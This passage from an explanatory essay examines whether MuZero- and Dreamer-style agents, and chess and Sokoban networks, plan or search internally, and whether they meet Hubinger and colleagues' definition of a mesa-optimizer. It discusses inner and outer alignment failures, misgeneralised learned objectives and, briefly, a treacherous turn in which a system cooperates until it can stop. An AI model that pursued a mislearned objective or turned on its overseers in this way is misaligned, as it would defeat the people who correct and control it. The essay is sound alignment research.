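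The penalty in Grill and colleagues' formula therefore also limits how much the model's mistakes affect the search, but it weakens as the search gets longer. With eight actions, its weight λ falls from about 0.15 at 50 simulations to about 0.02 at 5,000. The model's mistakes can then have more effect, which may be one reason scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell after thousands of simulations.

### Searching with a module missing

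If the modules can plan only together, a search that lacks one of them should fail. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and does not use the policy. Performance collapsed in the tasks they tested, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent that used five simulations to try each action once and then picked the one with the highest value played much worse than the policy network alone.

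The simulator makes no errors, so the problem must lie with the value function. It learns mostly from situations the policy leads to, and it can be badly wrong about others. Breadth-first search visits unfamiliar situations as readily as familiar ones and then picks the highest value it found, which may well be wrong.

He and colleagues instead removed the value function and estimated the value of each new node by playing random actions inside the model. With equal priors for all actions, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search in the true model. With the trained policy prior, search in the learned model did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

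The complete MuZero, which also uses the value network, played better than its policy network in Breakout, so the value network probably made the difference there. However, the test was hard for the learned model because it ran the model for up to 32 steps in Breakout, while training had covered only five. In a normal search, the value network evaluates each new node, so the model does not have to predict a long random game.

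The learned dynamics function is easier to replace. AlphaZero plans with the true rules, and Hamrick and colleagues' agents could use the real simulator with policy and value networks that had trained alongside a learned model. Planning doesn't require these particular modules to work together. They depend on one another largely because each makes errors that the others help limit. When He and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true one and estimated values by random play instead of with a network, the disadvantage of equal priors generally shrank quickly with more simulations.

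This dependence also limits how much planning helps in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that scores dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but these agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new type of maze. The delivery robot that turns left as soon as its model includes the crates is therefore an optimistic example. The robot also needs a policy that proposes the detour and a value function that scores it correctly.

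The claim that the modules plan only together is thus roughly right about MuZero's search, but the agent can play well without using all of them. In most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, the policy network did well without the search, the value function or any imagined steps, after a long training that used all of them.

He and colleagues speculate that the learned model may help mainly by giving the networks a better representation for predicting values and policies. Muesli's success in Atari without deep search is consistent with this. Schrittwieser and colleagues offer a related explanation for why MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go with a smaller network at each node. They suggest that each use of the dynamics function may add to the analysis of the position, so that the search tree stores computation as well as predictions. But a better representation alone cannot easily explain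 why MuZero still played about as well as AlphaZero in searches a hundred times longer than those in training, and He and colleagues did not test board games.

None of these experiments shows how the policy network chooses good moves without search. It might have stored suitable responses, or it might look ahead internally, and either could produce the same score.

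## Can one of the trained networks look ahead by itself?

MuZero's policy network outputs its probabilities in a single pass, and a hand-written search then compares possible futures. A pass through a deep network is itself a long computation, and part of it could be look-ahead, in which the network works out moves it might make later and uses them to choose its move now. Researchers have found look-ahead of this kind in a chess network whose training resembles MuZero's, and something closer to a full search in a network that plays Sokoban.

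### Does a built-in search make a learned one pointless?

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the part of Hubinger and colleagues' paper about when training produces searching systems, suggests that built-in search reduces the pressure to learn another search. The stronger the programmed search is, the less a learned one would add. They have in mind a design in which the code does the optimizing and the learned part supplies only the objective. They expected more pressure to learn search when none is built in. For example, a network that learned to play chess well just by scoring moves would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

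AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, seems to fit the prediction. It already had Monte Carlo tree search, so training put little pressure on its network to develop a second search inside each pass. A residual network (a standard design for processing images) might also be incapable of search. Neither reason is conclusive, because gradient descent can in principle produce a network that searches, regardless of the surrounding code. And if a value network learns to predict the results of games played with search, some internal search might improve its predictions.

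This exception matters for MuZero, whose networks learn partly from the results of the search. In the six-simulation example, a policy network that detected the reward behind the second fork without the search would have had a lower loss. A built-in search therefore makes learned look-ahead less useful for the agent's play, but training still pushes the network to predict what the search will find.

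### Two ways to copy a search

Training a policy network to imitate a search, a form of amortization, can produce very different networks. Suppose the delivery robot receives a floor plan and has to pick a corridor immediately. Its network might store the correct turn for every floor plan it has seen, or it might learn a procedure that traces each corridor on the plan and checks where it ends. Both networks would choose correctly at a familiar fork, but only the second would reliably do so when crates are in a new place.

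Good play in new situations doesn't prove that a network looks ahead, because a network can also learn rules of thumb that work in many situations. In chess, for example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could recognize this pattern without considering any later move. MuZero's good play in Atari with a single simulation could come from stored answers, rules of thumb or look-ahead.

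To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network. If it looks ahead, its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input) should contain information about future moves, and changing that information should change the current move. To show search in the fuller sense, researchers would also need evidence that the network compares alternatives and drops bad ones.

Predicting an agent's later moves from a network's activations isn't enough to show that the network looks ahead. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained separate networks to predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban. Access to the agent's activations moderately improved the predictions even for IMPALA, which they classify as non-planning. The activations may simply describe the current situation in a form that is easier to learn from.

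### A chess network that uses future moves

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the search. The network learned to imitate searches run by an earlier Leela model, so its training targets were similar to MuZero's. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with one forward pass per move.

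Jenner and colleagues tested it on chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

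The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether h4 matters before any piece has moved there. They used a method called activation patching:

1. They altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
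2. They ran the network on the altered position and saved its activations.
3. They ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much the log-odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), fell.

A large fall means the square held information the network needed. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square other than the altered square and the one where the first move lands lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

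The network also has to get this information to where it picks the first move. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues set the single number for this link to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing this link had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

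Another 78 heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the heads for the piece that would be on the third move's square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, so the network probably also uses some consequences of the third move.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. Given the square where the first move lands, it scores every square y as a possible destination for the third move:

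score(y) = h_yᵀ · Uᵀ · V · h₁

Here h_y and h₁ are the activations at square y and at the first move's square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The probe picked the correct square 92% of the time, but only 15% of the time when trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. The probe's training therefore can't explain most of its success.

In this study, "look-ahead" means that the network represents future moves along a good line of play and that these representations affect its current move. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. Their puzzles were also unusual in that the first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

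### How far ahead, and how reliably?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the seventh move, the player's fourth. A probe identified that move's square with low accuracy, but better than on a random network. In some puzzles, the head in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth and seventh moves. The head's importance depended on the pattern of squares involved. In puzzles where the first three moves land on three different squares, patching any single attention head had little effect.

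The study also tested whether the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, so the network uses information about future moves from both lines. The result is weaker evidence that the network compares where the lines lead, because with only two strong candidates, anything that makes one less probable tends to make the other more probable. Cruz concludes that the tests cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

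The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer ranked highest. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer ranked the winning move highest but the final output did not. Probes and patching on these puzzles gave results similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, so look-ahead still seemed to be working.

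The winning move was part of a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias the network towards safe play. They tested this by shifting the activations in a late layer in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The same change helped less in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The late layers still improve play overall, since the final layer raises the network's playing strength from about 1,670 to 2,268 Elo.

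These mistakes show how incomplete amortization can be. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, the winning move received 93% of the visits on average. So the network had learned enough to compute the answer in an intermediate layer, but not to output it. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move that the policy chose. A few lines of code comparing the two positions would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes, even though the network had already looked ahead.

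### A learned search in Sokoban

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a network that learns the box-pushing game Sokoban from rewards alone, with no separate world model or built-in search. It is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next, in a grid that matches the board. Its three layers each run three times before every action.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* requires a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained probes to read from the agent's memory at each square the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These probes, with only 160 parameters each, did far better than probes that received the board itself, and the directions read from memory usually formed connected routes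 from boxes to targets.

During the computation, these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some levels the network replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They altered its memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the test with patterns from random probes:

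| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random patterns varied widely (standard deviations reached 38 percentage points), so some random patterns also redirected the agent often. The trained patterns worked much more consistently, and the altered plans matched the new routes. This is strong evidence that the plans affect behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from individual examples.

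Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, helped fill this gap by working out how much of the network builds its plans. The memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the whole board. In 59 of them, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will later leave it in a certain direction. The network uses these channels in four steps:

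1. It marks short pieces of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Learned filters extend these pieces one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along the path and erase routes that lead nowhere.
4. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

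The third step is a simple form of evaluation, since the network rejects a route based on what lies at its end. The filters also contain part of a world model, because they encode which square a move leads to.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the plans depend on these 59 channels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. The rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. They also used their account to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After they multiplied the strength of the path-extending filters by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

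The extra computation also helps the agent in normal play. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking steps keep the agent from making greedy moves before its plan has settled, and that the agent sometimes gains this time by pacing around.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer. The case is stronger than in chess, because the network builds alternative routes, rejects some and acts on the one it selects. It is less certain whether the network has an explicit objective. They argue that the path numbers resemble a value function, but these numbers leave out the agent's per-step penalty of 0.1. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition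 depends on how strictly one reads their requirement that the system explicitly represents its objective.

The Sokoban results also weaken one of the arguments about AlphaGo. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports evidence of planning in a residual network too, so this type of network can probably do at least some internal planning.

### What about MuZero's and Dreamer's own networks?

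Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the networks inside MuZero or Dreamer, though one may exist. Chung and colleagues did the closest study of MuZero. From its current state and action, they could predict all of its next five actions in Sokoban 40% of the time, and 87% of the time when they also gave the predictor the path that the tree search had visited most. The hand-written search produces that path, so the result is not evidence for or against look-ahead within the policy network.

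*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) ran the world model of DreamerV2, the previous version, through 50 imagined steps and turned the predicted states into pictures. Such pictures show what the world model predicts when a program runs it forward, but they cannot show whether the actor uses these predictions when it picks an action.

Leela is the best available guide to MuZero, since both policy networks learn from the results of tree search. The evidence from Leela makes some look-ahead in MuZero's networks plausible, at least in board games. If those networks do look ahead, every simulation in the hand-written search contains a smaller look-ahead that does not appear in the code. The evidence leaves open whether built-in search affects what networks learn. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same network on the same game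 with and without search. The Sokoban agent can't serve as the comparison because its game, network and training all differ from Leela's.

Look-ahead might also occur in different parts of the two systems. In MuZero, errors in the predicted policy are used to train h and g as well as f, so h could learn to work out future moves before the search begins and store them in the latent state. A test for look-ahead in MuZero would have to examine all three functions.

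Dreamer has a recurrent memory like the Sokoban agent's. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* lists memory as a feature that makes learned search more likely, because a network can use it to save intermediate results. But the same training signal shapes both the Sokoban agent's memory and its actions, whereas Dreamer's memory is part of the world model, which the actor's loss is blocked from changing. Training the actor therefore cannot teach the memory to store the actor's plans. Any look-ahead the actor learns for choosing actions would have to happen mostly within its own layers, in the single pass between an observation and an action.

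## Does the combined system meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, scores them by an explicitly represented objective, and was itself found by a base optimizer. The combined MuZero system clearly meets the first condition, whether or not its networks look ahead by themselves. On a reasonable reading, it also meets the second. The third condition is the difficult one, because gradient descent found MuZero's objective and world model but not its search.

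### The three conditions in MuZero

MuZero meets the search condition when it runs its usual number of simulations. With only one simulation per move, it compares no alternatives, so the same trained networks are no longer part of an optimizer unless the policy network searches internally. Because the definition is about the algorithm a system runs rather than its behaviour, this holds even though the agent would still play well in Atari.

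The objective is less straightforward. The search scores each branch using the rewards that g predicts and the values that f predicts, and a programmer could print these numbers. But the preference for a loading bay is spread over the networks' parameters and isn't written in any line of the program. The value also combines the goal with a forecast of the agent's own behaviour, and Grill and colleagues' result implies that the policy prior is also part of what the search maximizes.

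On the more natural reading of "explicitly represented", an objective is explicit if the search gets its scores from a distinct function. MuZero then has an unusually clear explicit objective, much clearer than the path numbers in the Sokoban network. Hardly any trained network could qualify if a person had to be able to read the objective off the program. Hubinger and colleagues can't have meant this, because they hope for interpretability methods that would reveal what a trained system is optimizing for.

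The last condition is about where the optimizer came from. Before training starts, the parameters of h, g and f are random, and the program already runs Monte Carlo tree search with them. It plays badly because the scores are meaningless. Every set of parameters that gradient descent could have reached gives a system that searches, so training selected what the search aims at and which futures it predicts, but not whether the system searches.

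Hubinger and colleagues' wording supports both answers. Their glossary defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, and a learned algorithm as any of the algorithms that a base optimizer searches through. If each of those algorithms is tree search with a particular set of parameters, then MuZero is a mesa-optimizer. But their main text describes mesa-optimization as a model coming to perform optimization because this is useful for the task. Search is useful for MuZero's task, but MuZero searches because its programmers decided that it should.

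### Optimizers by design

The paper also discusses TreeQN, a relative of MuZero. TreeQN is a Q-learning agent, which learns a score for each action and computes it with a tree search over latent states. Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN to illustrate what a neural network optimizer could look like, but describe it as "an optimizer by design". They then imagine a plain deep Q-learning network, with no planner built in, that learns a similar algorithm.

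Hubinger and colleagues do the same with Universal Planning Networks, whose built-in optimization is gradient descent. They conclude that training a sufficiently expressive network could in principle produce a whole agent of this kind, including its optimization steps, because other researchers had shown that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. In both examples, they regard the existing system as a real optimizer but still look for a fully learned version, which suggests that they didn't consider the existing one a complete example of mesa-optimization.

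Another passage supports the opposite answer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmers could help keep a mesa-optimizer's objective close to the base objective by hard-coding a powerful search and combining it with a model trained directly to predict the base objective. They mention model-based reinforcement learning with reward prediction as one possible route, which is roughly what MuZero does in Atari. They call the result a mesa-optimizer even though its search is hand-written. Yet *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* says that hard-coded tree search might make mesa-optimizers less useful, as if the two were alternatives. The paper's usage is too inconsistent to settle the question.

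In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger et al. warn that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem. The term applies to the whole learned algorithm that chooses the action, so MuZero isn't ruled out just because none of its networks plans. But the same passage describes a mesa-optimizer as a neural network, and MuZero is several networks joined by ordinary code. That wording seems to be a side effect of the examples they had in mind, since a search toward the wrong objective is no safer when part of it runs outside a network.

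### Dreamer when it acts and when it trains

No one has shown that a trained DreamerV3 agent compares options when it acts, so on present evidence the acting system is not a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a table with a separately learned answer for every input cannot be one. An actor network is more flexible than a table, and a study of its activations might still find that it performs a search.

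The training loop is clearly an optimizer, and it gets its scores from the reward predictor and the critic. But programmers wrote this loop, so it is a base optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' terms. Part of its objective was learned, which is unusual, but their framework allows practitioners to either specify a base objective directly or train a model to provide it.

The same mistake can therefore be an inner alignment problem in MuZero and an outer alignment problem in Dreamer. Suppose the reward predictor gives the parcel in the left corridor 20 points instead of 2, so that left looks better than the 8.1 on the right. In both systems, the robot turns left and collects 2 points instead of 10. In MuZero, the search uses the wrong number when the robot reaches the fork. If we count MuZero as a mesa-optimizer, this is a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and Hubinger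 and colleagues call closing such gaps the inner alignment problem. In Dreamer, the wrong number trains the actor, which learns to turn left and does well by the objective that trained it. The error lies between that objective and what the programmers wanted, which makes it a problem of outer alignment.

This division applies only once training has stopped. Wu and colleagues' robots kept training while they acted in the physical world. If we count a robot and its training program as one system, that system does search, since the definition lists policies among the things an optimizer can search through. Like MuZero, it has a hand-written search guided by an explicit objective learned in training.

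### If a network learned the same search

We can test how much the origin of the search matters by changing only that. Suppose a second delivery robot has the same h, g and f as the first, but its tree search is replaced by a recurrent network that has learned to compute exactly what the search computed. At the fork from the six-simulation example, both robots compute 2 visits for left and 4 for right, and both turn right.

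The thought experiment assumes a perfect copy, but a real one would probably fail in some situations. Taufeeque and colleagues had to strengthen the filters of their Sokoban network before it could solve a 40-by-40 level, whereas a hand-written search can run for as long as the computer allows.

The second robot meets all three conditions, because training produced its search as well as its objective and world model. People disagree about whether the first robot should also be called a mesa-optimizer, and there is a good argument for each of the main answers.

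### The case for reserving the word

AI safety researchers normally use "mesa-optimizer" for optimizers that training produced, not for ones that people built. This restriction is useful because part of the worry about mesa-optimizers is unintended optimization, and MuZero doesn't have this problem, since its programmers wrote the search. If the term covered MuZero, it would no longer be limited to systems that might surprise their makers.

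The two robots behave identically, but the difference between them is real. A programmer can reduce the first robot's search to one simulation, record the whole tree or change the scoring rule, as Hansen and colleagues did with TD-MPC2. The second robot has no such rule to edit, and someone would have to find its search before limiting it. Further training could also strengthen the learned search or direct it toward a different goal, but it cannot rewrite the first robot's code.

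However, this doesn't affect what the robots pursue. If the shared reward predictor gives the parcel 20 points, both turn left. An engineer who concluded that the first robot was safe because it isn't a mesa-optimizer would have ruled out unintended search without checking the robot's objective.

### The case for looking at the objective

For other purposes it matters more that training supplied the objective. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that one of the paper's main distinctions is between the loss that trains a model and the objective that the model learns to follow. Once training ends, a system's actions depend on the objective it uses rather than on the base objective. A hand-written search will pursue a badly learned objective as competently as a learned search would.

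In a steered optimizer, programmers write an inner algorithm that learns a world model, makes plans and acts. An outer layer monitors it and sends rewards, and the inner algorithm learns to predict what brings these rewards and plans accordingly. The programmers know the algorithm from the start but don't know its goals at any given time, because those depend on a world model that becomes harder to interpret as it grows. Inner alignment then means that these goals match the formula the outer layer uses to calculate rewards.

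Programmers may not be able to write the goal directly into the inner algorithm, because the concepts the goal needs may not exist there until the algorithm has learned them. The delivery robot's code has no variable for "loading bay" to which a programmer could attach 10 points, so the preference has to come from rewards.

Like a steered optimizer, MuZero combines a known planner with a learned target. But a steered optimizer learns throughout one long period of use, so its goals can change as it works. MuZero learns from a huge number of separate games, and its parameters can stay fixed afterwards. The physical Dreamer robots are closer to a steered optimizer in this respect.

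Replacing the search supports this view, since both robots use the same scores and share any errors in them. But the result holds only at the moment of replacement, and what happens afterwards depends on how training affects the objective.

Suppose the reward predictor values the parcel at 7 instead of 2. At the familiar fork, the robot still turns right because 8.1 is greater than 7, so the error doesn't affect its behaviour. In another building, the loading bay is on the fifth step instead of the third. Turning right is then worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, so the robot turns left for a parcel that is actually worth 2.

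MuZero's training can correct this error before it causes trouble, because the reward term in its loss applies whenever the robot collects the parcel while exploring. If training instead adjusted a whole learned system only by the returns of its actions, an internal score of 7 would do as well as a score of 2, as long as the system turned right at the familiar fork. This is why Hubinger and colleagues suggest combining hard-coded search with direct reward prediction. Training then pushes the predictor to be accurate even where an inaccurate prediction would lead to good behaviour.

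Direct training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hubinger and colleagues add that the training data cannot determine what a learned model of the objective will predict in situations unlike those in the data. MuZero scores futures by predicted values as well as predicted rewards, so accurate reward predictions alone would not guarantee accurate scores.

Whether the objective was learned can't be the whole test either. A conventional chess program with a hand-written search might have only five numbers tuned by gradient descent, such as how many pawns a knight is worth. Its objective would be partly learned, but anyone could read it and work out how the program would score a new position. Nobody can do this for MuZero by inspection. Inner alignment seems to become more of a worry the harder the learned part is to understand, and a yes-or-no label doesn't capture that.

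### Selection and control

Both of these arguments depend on the premise that an optimizer has to search. In *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a direct response to the work on mesa-optimizers, Demski objects that this premise leaves out too much. He distinguishes selection from control, both of which people call optimization. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each, and output the best one it finds, whereas a control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile takes a single path to its target, and every correction on the way affects what it can do next.

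A system can control something effectively without search. Demski's examples include a thermostat, a plant and a guided missile, which might track its target with a simple world model and calculate its corrections from formulas. Even with a world model and a target, such a missile would have no objective of its own under the 2019 definition, because it never compares alternatives.

The definition excludes controllers like Dreamer's actor. Demski mentions that people often design controllers by searching in a model, for instance by training a network to control a robot inside a physics simulation. Dreamer does this with a learned simulation. The resulting agent outperformed MuZero in Hafner and colleagues' Atari tests, so a safety analysis limited to agents that search would miss the higher-scoring one.

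MuZero does both selection and control. Its tree search is selection because it compares many imagined futures without the robot carrying any of them out. Driving through the building is control because the robot takes one real path. Demski compares this distinction to the one between a map and the territory it describes. We can judge the search by how well it picks high-value options in the model, but we judge the robot by what happens in the corridors, so a perfect search can still produce a bad controller if the model is wrong.

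The search itself also involves a little control. Each simulation uses computing time that can't be recovered, so the PUCT rule has to choose well which branch to examine next. Demski describes the efficient part of any powerful search as control, and notes that selection becomes pure control as the resources needed to evaluate an option become infinite. MuZero is close to the selection end of this range with 800 simulations and at the control end with one.

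Demski doesn't claim there is a single correct distinction, and says he remains somewhat confused about the issue. He also gives a reason to keep search separate from control. A pure controller could be badly misaligned, but it doesn't compare futures, so it would not explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it has the opportunity to stop.

Hubinger and colleagues are less committed to search than their definition suggests. In a footnote, they say their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

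Among trained systems, mesa-searchers compare options internally, while mesa-controllers steer toward an outcome without doing so. The two can be hard to tell apart. Some recurrent networks keep adapting to a new task after their parameters have stopped changing, and Hubinger and colleagues considered research on such networks the closest existing work to mesa-optimization. In one standard task, the bandit problem, a network repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, which it can do by keeping a running estimate of each option's payout. A commenter on *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a forum discussion of these results, would not normally call that search, and doubts that the difference between mesa-search and mesa-control means very much.

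Under Demski's distinction between selection and control, replacing MuZero's hand-written search with the learned copy makes no difference, because both robots are controllers that use selection internally. If the search is instead replaced with a policy network that has stored its results, the robot still makes the same turn at every familiar fork. But it no longer performs selection, so by the 2019 definition there is no longer an optimizer.

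This seems too abrupt for predicting what the robot will do in the building it knows. It makes more sense for new situations, where a search can work out a fresh answer, although this advantage was very small when Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on new mazes.

### Optimization as movement toward a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) drops the requirement of an internal algorithm altogether. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on. For example, a team of builders and their construction site form an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the team puts it back.

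Flint's simplest computational example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps move the new number toward the answer. Most programs would output a wrong result or crash after such a change.

MuZero's search can recover in a similar way. After simulation 4 of the six-simulation example, right had two visits and an average return of 0.625. If a programmer then overwrites this average with 0, the next four simulations all go left. But left returns only 0.1 each time while the bonus for right grows, so simulation 9 goes right and finds the reward again. Right overtakes left in visits at simulation 13. A single pass through a network has no such loop, and the chess network often failed to recover when Jenner and colleagues replaced some of its activations. Flint accordingly does not count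 a feed-forward image classifier as an optimizing system.

If someone carries a trained Dreamer delivery robot a few metres back from the loading bay and it drives there again, the robot and the building together form an optimizing system, even though the actor may never compare two options. The 2019 definition gives a very different result.

Flint's approach still distinguishes Dreamer from MuZero, but by retargetability. He calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change gives it a new target without making it less robust. For example, flipping one sign in a robot's code might make it push a ball uphill instead of to the bottom of a valley. MuZero is retargetable through its reward predictor, but the acting Dreamer robot is more like Flint's example of a tree, which would grow leaves of a different shape only if someone changed the DNA in all its cells at once.

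He also discusses whether a person's liver is an optimizer that works to make money, since without a liver the person would earn nothing. He answers that the question is mistaken. The person and the economy together move toward a higher bank balance, and the liver is necessary for this, but in general such a system doesn't need to have one part that does the optimizing. The same answer applies to the question of which MuZero module is the optimizer. The value function and the world model both help the robot reach the bay, but that doesn't make either of them an optimizer with its own plan to get there.

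This definition is general enough to cover very simple things. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and Flint treats the difference between weak and strong cases as a matter of degree. The definition also describes what a system tends to do, not how it does it, so it gives the same result for the robot with the hand-written search and the robot with the learned copy, since both reach the bay from the same places. To find out whether a system contains a search and who could switch it off, an inspector needs the 2019 definition or something like it.

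Calling MuZero a "mesa-optimizer" is defensible but easy to misunderstand. "A hand-written optimizer with a learned objective" is more accurate, because it makes clear that the search is explicitly programmed and that the objective might still be wrong.

### The architectures compared

In the table, a learned function counts as an explicit objective if the search gets its scores from it.

| System | Does it search through options? | Does the search use an explicit objective? | What did training find? |
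|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes, with tree search at every move | Yes, predicted rewards and values | The objective, policy and world model, but not the search |
| MuZero with one simulation | No, unless the policy network does so internally | No, the highest prior decides | The policy |
| AlphaZero | Yes, with tree search at every move | Yes, predicted values and the results of finished games | The value function and policy, but not the search or the rules |
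| TreeQN | Yes, as part of scoring its actions | Yes, learned scores | The learned parts, but not the search |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes, over short action sequences at every step | Yes, predicted rewards and values | The objective, policy and world model, but not the search |
| DreamerV3, acting | Nobody has shown that it does | No known search that could use one | The policy and the memory it relies on |
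| DreamerV3, training loop | Yes, through possible policies | Yes, predicted rewards and values | The objective and world model, but not the loop |
| Leela's policy network alone | It looks ahead, but may not compare alternatives | Unknown | The look-ahead |
| Sokoban network (DRC) | Yes, it builds routes and rejects some | Disputed | The search and whatever objective it has |
| MuZero with a learned copy of its search (imaginary) | Yes | Yes, predicted rewards and values | The objective, policy, world model and search |

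## Is the combined system one agent or several?

Reinforcement-learning researchers conventionally call the whole program an agent, however many parts it has. This leaves open whether the parts pursue a shared goal or separate ones. In Dreamer, for example, the actor learns to get high imagined returns, while the critic learns only to predict them. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't help in counting the agents, because it is about whether a system searches.

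*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, a definition that experiments can test. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

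### Mechanism variables

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Three variables describe one trial: the mouse's decision D, its position X, and its utility U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

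An ordinary causal graph of this trial is D → X → U. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each variable, written with a tilde. The mechanism variable sets how the original variable depends on its causes. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the slipperiness p, and Ũ is the cheese distribution q. The result is a mechanised causal graph, which can also have arrows between the mechanisms.

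Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If q changes to 0.1, these numbers swap. A mouse that knew about the change would go left, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If p changes to 0.25 instead, the numbers also swap, and the mouse should aim left in order to slip right, so there is also an arrow from X̃ to D̃.

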